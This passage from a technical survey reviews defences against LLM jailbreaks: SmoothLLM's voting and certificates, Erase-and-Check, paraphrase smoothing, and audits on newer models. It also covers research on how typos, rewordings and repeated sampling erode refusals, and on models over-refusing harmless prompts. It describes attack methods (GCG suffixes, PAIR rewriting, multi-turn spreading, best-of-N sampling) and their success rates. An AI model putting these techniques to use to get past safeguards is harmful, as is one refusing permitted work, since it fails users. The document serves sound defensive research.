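4. If more than half of the replies are harmful, return one of the harmful replies at random. Otherwise return one of the harmless replies at random.

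The vote decides only whether the user gets a harmful or a harmless reply. The user always receives the reply to one altered copy of the prompt, not a combination of several replies.

Suppose the model refuses each copy with probability 0.8, independently of the others. With 10 copies, it refuses a majority (at least six) about 97% of the time, so voting cuts the failure rate from 20% to about 3%. If the model refuses each copy with probability 0.4, it refuses a majority only about 17% of the time, down from 40% with a single copy. Voting makes the more common behaviour even more likely, and the effect grows with the number of copies. With 100 copies and a probability of 0.4, the model refuses a majority less than 2% of the time.

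SmoothLLM treats a tie as harmless, which raises the two figures for 10 copies to 99.4% and 37%. A threshold lower than a majority can be safer. A program that returned a harmless reply whenever at least one of the 10 copies produced one would succeed 99.4% of the time even at a probability of 0.4. But this program depends more on the judge, because if all 10 replies are harmful and the judge mistakes one for harmless, the user gets that reply.

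### The certificate and its assumption

Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee for the vote by assuming that every suffix is k-unstable for some k. This means that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and succeeds if fewer do.

Let the prompt have m characters, s of them in the suffix, and let the defence pick M characters at random in each copy and replace them. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The probability that a copy defeats the attack is then

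α = Σ C(s, i)·C(m − s, M − i)/C(m, M), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and s.

Each term is the probability that exactly i of the M chosen characters lie in the suffix. (The full formula also allows for a random replacement that happens to match the old character, which has a probability of 1%.) The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies defeat the attack:

P(success) = Σ C(N, t)·α^t·(1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2, rounded up, to N.

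Take a prompt of 200 characters, half of them in the suffix, and 10 copies with 20 replaced characters each. The result depends heavily on k:

| Changes needed to stop the attack, k | Chance that one copy stops it, α | Chance that the defence succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 87% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 57% | 79% |
| 12 | 23% | 5% |

On average, about ten of the replaced characters fall in the suffix, so the guarantee drops sharply if an attack still works after more changes than that. The defender cannot determine k from the prompt, because it is a property of the attack. The proof also has a gap, because the definition of k-unstable holds the harmful request fixed, while the defence changes characters throughout the prompt. The formula assumes that changes to the request have no effect.

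### Results and costs in 2023 and 2024

Robey and colleagues compared SmoothLLM with a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds very improbable. They used attacks from GCG and from PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language. These are the average success rates on Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 10 copies and 5% of the characters changed:

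| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 23.75% | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| PAIR | 53% | 35.75% | 21.25% |

Against gibberish suffixes, the filter worked as well as SmoothLLM and took much less computation. SmoothLLM did better than the filter against PAIR, although 47% of the PAIR attacks on Vicuna still succeeded. In the preprint, Robey et al. claimed the state of the art against four attacks, but in the abstract of the journal version (2025) they claim only "improved robustness".

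The altered copies also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and scattered changes to 5% of the characters, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 64.3%. Changing a continuous block instead lowered the score only to 70.3%. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, scattered changes lowered the score from 33.8% to 24.8%, about the same as guessing.

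As a remedy, Robey and colleagues suggest returning the model's reply to the unaltered prompt whenever at least one copy gets a harmless reply. They report similar protection and no loss on an instruction-following test. This description must contain a mistake, because the reply to an unaltered jailbreak is the harmful one.

Ten copies also take about ten times the computation. The copies can run in parallel, so on one graphics processor the time per prompt rose only from 3.7 seconds with two copies to 4.2 seconds with ten. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs at least 10,000 times as many queries to find a suffix as SmoothLLM needs to defend against it. But an attacker makes those queries only when preparing an attack, while the defender has to run the extra copies for every prompt, including harmless ones.

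The judge adds computation and can distort the results. When Robey and colleagues changed 20% of the characters, the model sometimes replied that the question made no sense. They counted this as a successful attack because the reply contained none of the refusal phrases on their list. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) found that SmoothLLM performs better when the judge is a language model, but the developer then has to run that model too.

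### A probability instead of a breaking point

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really have a breaking point. They generated GCG and PAIR attacks from 500 harmful prompts for small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and measured how often the attacks still worked after k characters had changed. The success rate declined gradually and levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered changes, the fitted curve is

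0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This gives 5.8% after five changes, 4.4% after six, and never less than 1.3%. The success rate of PAIR attacks generally declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher value, which makes sense because their effect depends more on meaning than on exact characters.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more of its characters have changed. The lower bound on α is then the old value multiplied by 1 − ε. (They also correct an error in the original formula, which has C(M, i) in place of C(s, i).) In the example with k = 8, setting ε to 5% lowers α from 87% to 83%, but lowers the defence's chance of success only from 99.9% to 99.7%.

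The estimate of ε is the weak point, because the assumption concerns random changes to a single attack but the fitted curve averages over many attacks. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every attack survives 5% of its random changes. Ten copies would then fail against only about three attacks in a million. It could also mean that one attack in 20 survives every change and the rest survive none. In that case the defence fails 5% of the time, however many copies it uses. Telling the two cases apart would require repeated trials on each attack separately.

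Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only models with seven billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the fitted numbers may not carry over to other models or attacks. A developer would have to fit a new curve for each combination of model and attack, so the guarantee covers only attacks like those already measured.

### Rewriting the prompt

Later variants try to disrupt an attack while keeping the prompt readable. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that changing characters reduces normal performance too much for the protection it provides. Its method, SemanticSmooth, instead alters the prompt while preserving its meaning, for example by paraphrasing, summarising or translating it, and then votes as before. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) substitute synonyms and discard copies whose meaning differs too much from the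 original. They report stronger guarantees with less computation than earlier certified methods.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. It also points out that most other variants need a second language model to paraphrase prompts or judge replies, which adds computation and gives the developer another model to defend.

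Paraphrasing should work well against gibberish, because a paraphrase is unlikely to reproduce it. But if a jailbreak works through its meaning, for instance by presenting a harmful request as part of a story, a faithful paraphrase preserves the attack.

### Tests on newer models

Many tests still use old models. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), for example, evaluates its method on Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, by contrast, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. They collected 100 ordinary-language jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and ran several defences with the recommended settings.

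| Defence | Average over six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM, 10 copies | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| SemanticSmooth, 7 copies | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Masking words and refilling them, 7 copies | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |

The figures are the attacks' success rates, which depended far more on the choice of model than on the choice of defence. The other four models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so a defence could lower the rate only for Phi-4 and Granite.

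SmoothLLM's certificate gives no guarantee for these prompts. The harmful content runs through the whole text instead of being confined to a suffix, and changing a tenth of the characters leaves the meaning clear. The number of changes needed to stop the attack, k, is then larger than the number the defence makes, so the formula puts the defence's success probability at zero.

The increase on Phi-4 from 24% to 38% is harder to explain. Voting can make a frequent failure almost certain, but if a harmful result requires six harmful replies out of ten, voting alone can multiply the average failure rate by at most about 1.23, which would raise 24% to about 30%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the altered characters make the text look less like the requests Phi-4 learned to refuse. If so, more changes should make the effect larger, but they did not test this. The increase may also be due to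 chance. Its p-value is about 0.03, but it is one of 30 comparisons, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The audit's 100 prompts per model are also too few to rule out a modest benefit from SmoothLLM on Granite, but they show that the near-total protection reported against GCG does not extend to these attacks. The clearest improvement came from hiding 30% of the words and having the model fill them in, which halved the attack success rate on Granite but did not help Phi-4.

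*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested SemanticSmooth, with summaries as the only kind of copy, on models that accept both images and text. A set of attacks that disguise the request by encoding it had a combined success rate of 81% with five copies and 83% with ten. That difference is well within chance, and extra copies do not help when most of them carry the same attack.

Few of these tests include attackers who adapt to the defence. Robey and colleagues found that suffixes optimised against a simplified SmoothLLM worked no better than ordinary ones, but an attacker who knows about the random changes can look for prompts that still work after them.

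### How the guarantee compares with the one for images

Randomized smoothing certifies every image within a certain distance of the original, relying only on the measured vote. SmoothLLM also takes a vote over random copies, but its theorem gives only the probability of stopping one attack that is already known to fail after k changes. It does not cover every prompt near the original.

A defender could measure the vote on a prompt, as with images, but would also need a theorem that limits how far an attacker can shift it. Such theorems exist for text, though they cover only very small changes. Suppose each copy of a 100-word prompt hides each word independently with probability 0.9, and the model refuses all the copies. An attacker who replaces r words can affect only the copies that show at least one of them. A copy hides all r with probability 0.9^r, which stays above one half for up to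 six words. The model therefore still refuses most copies, whichever six words the attacker replaces and whatever replaces them. But the model must recognise a harmful request from about ten of its hundred words. If the copies hide only 30% of the words, the guarantee does not cover even one replacement.

Erase-and-Check, another defence from 2023, provides a guarantee against added suffixes without using random copies. It deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the request itself, so the defence catches at least as many harmful prompts with such suffixes as the filter catches without them.

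| Method | What the guarantee assumes | What it proves | Changes it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing for images | The measured vote on noisy copies, with a small chance of error | The voted label stays the same | Every change up to a certified length |
| SmoothLLM | The attack is a suffix that fails after k changes | A probability of stopping that attack | Only suffixes that fit the assumption |
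| Erase-and-Check | The filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests | At least the same detection rate | Every added suffix of up to d tokens |

Erase-and-Check comes closer to the image guarantee because a developer can measure the filter's accuracy in advance, and the proof then holds for all suffixes up to the length limit. It gives no protection when a harmful request is spread through the text. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, attacks on Erase-and-Check had an average success rate of 13.2%, almost the same as without a defence, whether it deleted 10% of the prompt or half.

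*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) notes that existing guarantees for language models apply only to single messages. The four models that refused all 100 single prompts in the audit gave harmful answers in 5% to 76% of conversations when Pratap and colleagues spread requests over four messages. This happened even though a separate program was monitoring each conversation for signs of an attack.

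## Refusals under small changes of wording, 2024 to 2026

SmoothLLM works because random edits break many jailbreaks, but a few random typos can also lead a model to answer a plain harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the first broad measurement of this effect in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*. They tested 17 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and ran a smaller test on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

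### Typos in harmful requests

The requests came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 prompts spread evenly over 45 classes, from threats to unqualified medical advice. For each request and each kind of edit, Vega and colleagues made 25 randomly altered copies and ran the model at temperature zero, so any change in the answer came from the edit. Three kinds of edit replaced, inserted or deleted scattered characters, and three others added a single random string before, after or inside the request. The number of characters edited was always 5% of the request's length, or four characters in a request of 90.

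A language model trained as a judge decided whether each reply complied with the original request. Because the judge makes mistakes, Vega and colleagues set a minimum number of compliant replies out of 25 for each type of change: two for deletions and insertions, three for replacements, and one for strings added at the beginning or end. They chose these thresholds by comparing the judge's decisions with people's on 1,220 cases.

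The results for five safety-trained models were:

| Model | Original requests answered | Characters replaced | Characters inserted | Characters deleted | Random string added (average of three positions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | +13.6 | +12.4 | +14.7 | +4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | +10.2 | +9.6 | +16.4 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | +5.3 | +4.2 | +11.6 | +3.8 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | +19.6 | +19.8 | +21.3 | +6.8 |
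| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | +21.6 | +16.0 | +19.8 | +9.8 |

The last four columns give the increase in percentage points when the model received 25 altered copies instead of the original. Llama 3 refused 344 of the 450 original requests. With characters deleted, it answered 74 more requests, so at least 21% of its refusals turned into answers within 25 tries. The share may be higher, because the model may also have refused some altered requests that it had answered in their original wording.

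These figures measure how often someone succeeds by sending 25 copies and keeping the best result, not q(x), the chance that one random copy loses the refusal. They also start from a high baseline, because SORRY-Bench includes classes of requests that some developers do not train their models to refuse.

GPT-4o answered 34.9% of the original requests. Deleting characters raised this rate by 9.3 percentage points, and the other edits raised it by 2.7 to 5.3 points. Adding an instruction to be safe before the conversation lowered Llama 3's rate on the original wording from 23.6% to 9.1%, but deleting characters still raised it by 10.7 points.

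Searching for a good rewording is much more effective than editing at random. Vega and colleagues compared their random edits with PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites the request, and allowed PAIR 27 attempts per request. If one compliant reply counts as success for both methods, PAIR raised Llama 3's compliance by 75 points and the best random edit by 25. For Llama 2, the increases were 84 and 25 points. These figures somewhat overstate PAIR's advantage, because PAIR often makes the request milder until the model answers, and the judge may still count the mild reply as a success. Adding typos doesn't change what is requested.

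### Size, quantisation and adversarial training

Larger models tended to refuse edited requests more often, but there were exceptions. Averaged over the three character edits, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered 28.7% of requests and the 13-billion version answered 24.6%. Phi 3 Small answered 36.9%, but the larger Phi 3 Medium answered 53.3%.

Some of these differences existed before any edit. Subtracting each model's rate on the original wording measures fragility better, and on this measure size matters less. The rate rose by 13.6 points for the smaller Llama 2 and 10.6 for the larger, and by 18.6 and 20.2 points for the smaller and larger Vicuna. From smallest to largest, the increases were 26, 20 and 24 points for the three Phi 3 models and 30, 21 and 19 for the three Qwen 2 models.

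Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Storing weights and activations in 8 bits changed the results by less than five points. Storing the weights in 4 bits did more harm, and for Llama 3 a test using only the original wording would have missed nearly all of it. Llama 3's compliance with the original requests rose only from 23.6% to 24.7%, while its average compliance after character edits rose from 35.6% to 50.5%. Llama 2 barely changed. Qwen 2 seemed to become safer, but Vega and colleagues think this was because its replies had become worse in general.

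Adversarial training gave strong protection but had a serious drawback. Another team had retrained a version of Zephyr 7B, a model without explicit safety training, to refuse requests with suffixes from GCG, the gradient-based attack. Those suffixes were 20 tokens long, or about 25 characters. Vega and colleagues added random suffixes of different lengths to harmful requests and to 80 harmless ones.

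| Length of the random suffix | Harmful requests answered at least once in 25 copies: original model | The same, retrained model | Replies that complied with harmless requests: original model | The same, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 characters | 93.8% | 70.5% | 90.6% | 81.5% |
| 25 characters | 94.2% | 25.5% | 84.9% | 44.7% |
| 50 characters | 94.9% | 19.8% | 84.2% | 41.2% |

The retrained model still answered most harmful requests that had a short suffix, and it refused more than half of the harmless requests that had a long one, often in the exact words of the refusal used in training. It had apparently learned to treat gibberish as a sign of danger. It still answered 86% of harmful requests altered by scattered deletions, which leave no suffix to recognise, compared with 96% for the original Zephyr.

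Circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal representations when they lead towards harmful output, was more robust. It reduced compliance after character edits from 86% to 33% for Mistral 7B and from 36% to 16% for Llama 3.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. The pattern may have persisted in later models, and we can partly check this against later studies.

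### Later measurements on harmful requests

*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a small test on Llama 3.1 8B and two newer open models, Qwen3 8B and a small version of Gemma 4. The test used 50 harmful requests, each in a clean version, one with three or four ordinary typing errors, and one with an error in every second word. The models' decision to refuse or comply changed in 27 of 294 pairs of clean and altered requests (9.2%). With the altered request, they switched from refusing to complying in 15 pairs and from complying to refusing in 12.

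Most of the changes came from the heavily altered version, with rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen. The paper describes these as changes towards compliance, but they add up to about 22 cases, more than the 15 it recorded, so they probably include changes towards refusal as well. The remaining changes, about five, came from roughly 150 pairs with ordinary typing errors, a rate of 3%.

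A single random typo hardly affects the average rate of compliance. It led to only three more harmful answers in 294 pairs, because almost as many answers turned into refusals as refusals into answers. But an attacker who can retry loses almost nothing when an altered copy is refused, and needs only one answer to succeed. Trying 25 random copies can therefore be useful even if a single copy is as likely to restore a refusal as to remove one.

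Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with rewordings instead of typos. He started with 66 requests that GPT-4.1 refused and 65 that GPT-4o refused, most of them for malware or ransom messages. He reworded each one 25 times by giving the model a role, changing the amount of detail, adding a restriction, making the request hypothetical or making it more abstract. He sorted the replies by hand into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance.

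| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded requests refused | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Partial compliance | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Full compliance | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Original requests with at least one refusal lost in 25 | 31.8% | 27.7% |

The lost refusals were concentrated in a minority of requests. GPT-4o's 71 lost refusals all came from 18 of the 65 requests, which lost about 16% of their refusals. If every request had had the same failure rate of 4.4%, about two-thirds of them would have lost at least one refusal. The result for GPT-4.1 is almost the same, with 87 lost refusals from 21 of 66 requests. But 25 tries per request are too few to show that the remaining requests are safe, because a request with a failure rate as high as 11% would still have a 5% chance of showing no failures.

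The content requested affected compliance more than how Heverin reworded the request. GPT-4.1 complied at least partly with 24% of the rewordings that asked for ransom text, 9% of those that asked for software that records keystrokes, and none that asked for other malware code. For GPT-4o the figures were 16%, 7% and zero. The kind of rewording had a statistically detectable but small effect, with an association with the outcome below 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both models.

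Some of the rewordings change what is requested, although Heverin describes them as small and meaning-preserving. For example, an abstract description of a malicious program is less than the program itself, so it may be reasonable for a model to provide the description but refuse to write the program. Heverin also did not send each original request another 25 times, so some of the lost refusals may be due to randomness in the models' replies rather than to the rewording.

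*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) uses machine translation to try to reword harmful requests without changing their meaning. It avoids safety-trained models because, according to the paper, they refuse or distort exactly the requests that matter, while translation software has no safety filter. Each request is translated into another language and back, and the result is kept only if its wording differs from the original by a suitable amount. The other three versions are a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and a changed framing. The paper acknowledges that three of the four versions are not independent tests because they rely on the same translation software.

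None of the results so far come from the most capable models of 2026. The newest closed models in this section are GPT-4.1 and, in the tests of harmless requests below, o3, both of which OpenAI released in April 2025. Vega and colleagues' results on model size are too irregular to extrapolate from.

### Harmless requests that a model refuses

A change of wording can also make a model refuse a harmless request. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) introduces ParaGuard, a collection of 2,000 harmless prompts that look somewhat risky, each with five paraphrases. Automatic filters checked that each paraphrase was close to the original in meaning, used different wording, and looked neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. The study ran nine models on the prompts at temperature zero with a safety instruction, and counted a reply as a refusal if it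 contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "not allowed".

Anonto and colleagues wanted to know how often a model refuses a prompt while accepting close paraphrases of it. For each refused prompt they found the five most similar accepted ones and calculated a confusion score for each pair:

0.4 × (difference in token embeddings) + 0.1 × (difference in token probabilities) + 0.5 × (difference in perplexity).

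Perplexity measures how improbable the model finds the text. A refusal counts as severely confused if its average score is at least 0.75.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Refusals that count as severely confused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
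| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |

Mistral 7B refused 499 of 10,724 harmless prompts and Qwen3 refused 500, but their confusion rates differed by a factor of 100. Anonto and colleagues conclude that one can infer little about a model's consistency from how many prompts it refuses.

The conclusion is plausible, but the confusion score is doubtful evidence for it. A refusal seems most arbitrary when the model accepts a nearly identical prompt, yet the score rises as the refused and accepted prompts become more different in the model's own terms. The score also tends to be higher for a model that accepts few prompts, such as Llama 2 13B, which accepted only 38%, because the nearest accepted prompt will often be further away. A simpler statistic, which the published tables do not include, would be the share of the 2,000 groups in which a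 model accepts some versions and refuses others.

Anonto and colleagues also report that confusion in Mistral 7B is greatest when it refuses safe-looking paraphrases and lowest when it refuses risky-looking ones, but this finding rests on very few cases. The rates of 59%, 64% and 28% for three of their categories are 19 of 32 refusals, 9 of 14 and 5 of 18. Mistral also refused 9.8% of the risky-looking paraphrases (18 refusals) and 6.4% of a safe-looking group of similar size (11 refusals). This difference would be expected if the model reacts to alarming words as well as to the request itself, but chance could also easily produce it.

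*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) looks for a cause in the training data. Refusal examples typically have a stock apology followed by a reason that refers to the request. The paper compares models trained on apologies alone with models trained on reasons alone, with the reasons either general or specific to the request, to test which part helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that has mostly learned when to apologise might well react to surface features, much as the retrained Zephyr reacted to gibberish.

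### Explanations: unfamiliar tokens

Vega and colleagues suggest that character edits work by changing how the software splits the text into tokens. A misspelled word becomes several fragments instead of its usual token. The model can often still work out the meaning, but the token sequence looks unlike the requests it learned to refuse in training.

Several results fit this. Scattered edits, which break up many words, had a larger effect than a single added string, which leaves most of the request intact. When Vega and colleagues doubled the edits to 10% of the characters, the effect of character edits tended to grow, but the effect of added strings stayed about the same. In *Latent Undertow*, an error in every second word changed far more decisions than three or four errors per message.

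But unfamiliar tokens cannot be the whole explanation. Adding a random string to the end of the request raised Qwen 2's compliance by ten points, even though the words of the request were unchanged. Heverin's rewordings contained no deliberate misspellings.

### Explanations: a decision in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The paper compares models before and after safety training and finds that their token probabilities differ mostly at the beginning of a reply. It also shows that a model without safety training becomes nearly as safe as one with it if its replies are made more likely to open with a standard refusal, because the rest of the reply then follows from the opening.

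This would explain why a tiny edit can change an entire reply. Suppose the opening word of a refusal has a probability of 52% and that of a compliant answer has 45%. At temperature zero, the model refuses. If a typo moves four points from the first to the second, the compliant opening leads by 49% to 48%, and the model writes a complete answer. Heverin's results are consistent with an all-or-nothing choice, since full compliance was two to three times as common as partial compliance.

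Later papers build on this observation. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) points out that defenders can also use the effect, by protecting the first few tokens. However, it finds that existing defences of this kind make unstable decisions on borderline prompts. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the effect to the way a language model continues whatever it has already written. It argues that the problem extends beyond the opening, so a reply that starts safely can still become unsafe.

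*ShallowDefend* (2026) delays the decision by having the model first write an assessment of the conversation. The model then commits to a decision and replies. The effect of training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision, which removes an easy target for attackers who can dictate the first words of a reply. But the reply still depends heavily on the decision, and overwriting it made replies safer or less safe to match the new decision. These findings don't settle whether typos change an assessment less often than they change an opening word.

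The theory of the first few words explains the size of the change but not which requests are affected. Refusals to write malware code and ransom text presumably begin in much the same way, yet in Heverin's tests only the refusals to write malware code survived every rewording.

### Explanations: requests near a boundary

Some requests may be borderline. If a model would refuse a request 60% of the time rather than 99.9%, it has little margin, and a small edit can change the decision either way, just as a small change of brightness can relabel an image near a classifier's decision boundary.

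This predicts that failures will be concentrated in a minority of requests, as Heverin's results show, and will go in both directions, as *Latent Undertow* shows. The retrained Zephyr's failures were also concentrated. With a 25-character suffix, it answered 4.6% of all copies of the harmful requests. If the failures had been spread evenly across requests, about 69% of the requests would have been answered at least once in 25 copies, but only 25.5% were.

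Random sampling should also reveal the close calls between refusing and answering, without any edits to the request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examines how random seeds and temperature alone affect refusals. When Vega and colleagues sent Llama 3 each unaltered request 25 times at temperature 1, it answered 44.9% of them at least once, up from 23.6% at temperature zero. Deleting characters as well raised that share by only 4.0 points. It raised the share by 6.2 points for Llama 2 and 6.7 for Phi 3, but lowered it by 8.7 for Llama 3.1. The counting method partly explains these small gains and the drop, because a request with deletions counted as answered only after two compliant replies, while an unaltered request needed only one. Still, sampling and typing errors seem to expose largely the same weakness. Confirming this would require comparing individual requests, not just the totals.

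The explanation risks being circular if the only evidence that a request is near the boundary is that its refusal flips. An independent measure of distance from the boundary would make it testable. One possible measure comes from *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which records a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, for harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusal. Across 18 versions of a model, a score based on this direction had a correlation of 0.93 with measured behaviour. None of the studies discussed here has used it to predict which wordings will flip a refusal. It is also not always reliable, since one deliberately uncensored version of Llama had a positive alignment with the refusal direction yet answered 94% of harmful requests.

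If refusals fail because they are close calls, training should widen the margin. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) tries to do this with 100 plain harmful requests and jailbroken versions of them. The model's own refusal of each plain request is the training target for its reply to the jailbroken version. The paper tests the trained model on 100 other requests. The method depends on the model securely refusing the plain request, and Vega and colleagues' results show that models do not always do so.

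### Explanations: basins in weight space

In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) added random noise to all the weights of three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, instead of changing their input. They measured general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusals. Performance stayed almost constant up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed, a shape they call a basin. Refusals survived as much noise as basic language ability did in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but disappeared sooner in the Mistral model.

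However, when Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, they found that a very small step in that direction destroyed every ability. Similarly, random noise in the input has little effect on image classifiers, while a deliberately chosen change has a large one.

Chen and colleagues prove a link between the two by applying the randomized smoothing formula to weights instead of pixels. If a model scores well on average when random noise of size σ is added to each weight, the formula limits how far any further change to the weights, even in the worst direction, can lower that average. They call the guarantee loose, and it is very loose for a large model. It is useful only for changes up to a few σ long, while random noise of size σ in each of eight billion weights has a total length of about 89,000σ.

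Chen and colleagues connect changes in a model's weights to jailbreaks. A model's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, so changing the matrix can have the same effect on later layers as changing the input. They conclude that a model fragile to one kind of change must be fragile to the other. This argument assumes the input can be any list of numbers, but the text a user types can produce only a limited set of these lists. The argument therefore does not show that any actual wording has the harmful effect.

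The idea of basins fits the broad pattern for wording, since a model still refuses most randomly altered copies of a refused request, while a search such as PAIR usually finds a version it answers. It does not explain why some requests are more fragile than others. A model can also lose some of its margin without this showing on the exact prompts. Quantisation changes all the weights slightly, and the 4-bit version of Llama 3 seemed almost unchanged on the original requests but answered 15 percentage points more of them after random typos. A basin might therefore turn out narrower when measured with altered prompts.

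### Noise inside the model

Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added random noise to the activations of every layer while the model was running. They report that this increased the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27%. The noise leaves the request and the weights unchanged, and a person who can only type prompts cannot add it.

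Shahani and Scheutz chose the noise levels for each model after a trial run, keeping levels at which the results differed clearly from normal but the text remained readable. The experiment therefore shows that such levels exist for most of the models, not that typical noise causes this much harm. They found no such level for Qwen2.5, because it went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output. They suggest that its additional reinforcement learning made its refusals more robust, but the evidence for this is weak, because Qwen2.5 is only one model and differs from the others in many ways.

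They also conclude that deeper safety training gives no extra protection. They based this on an experiment in which they trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on school mathematics for different lengths of time and measured how well it solved problems under noise. Longer training gave better results without noise, but at high noise levels all versions did about equally badly. The experiment did not test whether refusals behave the same way.

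## From one attempt to thousands, 2024 to 2026

Vega and colleagues tried each harmful request 25 times. A simple script can repeat a request thousands of times, and people send popular models billions of prompts a day, so a failure too rare to show up in an ordinary test can be almost certain to happen in use.

Let q be the probability that one attempt loses the refusal. An attempt may be a random edit of the request, a freshly sampled reply to the unchanged request, or both. If attempts are independent, the refusal survives all N of them with probability (1 − q)^N, so the probability of failure within N attempts is

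1 − (1 − q)^N.

If each attempt independently has a small probability q of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% after 1/q attempts and 95% after 3/q. A request that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts will therefore probably fail at least once within 1,000 attempts, and very probably within 3,000.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of repeating a request without changing its wording. Each model answered each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests once at temperature zero and then 10,000 times at temperature 1, and a second model judged the replies.

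| Model | Requests with a harmful reply at temperature zero | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A judge that occasionally labels a harmless reply as harmful inflates the figures in the last column. But if it does so about equally often for each model, these errors alone can't explain such large differences between models.

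Some requests must fail far more easily than others, because these results don't fit a single value of q. If every request to Phi-4 had the same failure rate, 27.1% after 10,000 samples would imply a q of about 3 in 100,000. Even one harmful reply among 313 single answers would then be very unlikely, and Phi-4 gave three. Those answers were generated at temperature zero, so they are not random samples, but a request whose most likely reply is harmful presumably also fails often when sampled.

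### When requests differ

Suppose 10 requests out of 100 have q = 50% and the other 90 have q = 0.1%. Only about 19% of the requests fail within 100 attempts, because the 10 weak ones fail almost at once and most of the others survive. If every request had the average failure rate of 5.1%, 99.5% of them would fail. For a given average failure rate, the share of requests that have failed within N attempts is highest when all of them have the same q.

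Variation can also change the shape of the curve. Hughes and others reported in 2024 that, across several models and kinds of input, the share of harmful requests still refused after N random attempts falls roughly as a power of N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is puzzling, because (1 − q)^N falls exponentially, which is much faster. They reanalysed the data for 159 harmful requests and confirmed that each request individually follows the exponential curve. They found the same combination of a power law overall and an exponential curve for each item when small models repeatedly attempted 128 mathematics problems, with a correct answer taking the place of a successful attack.

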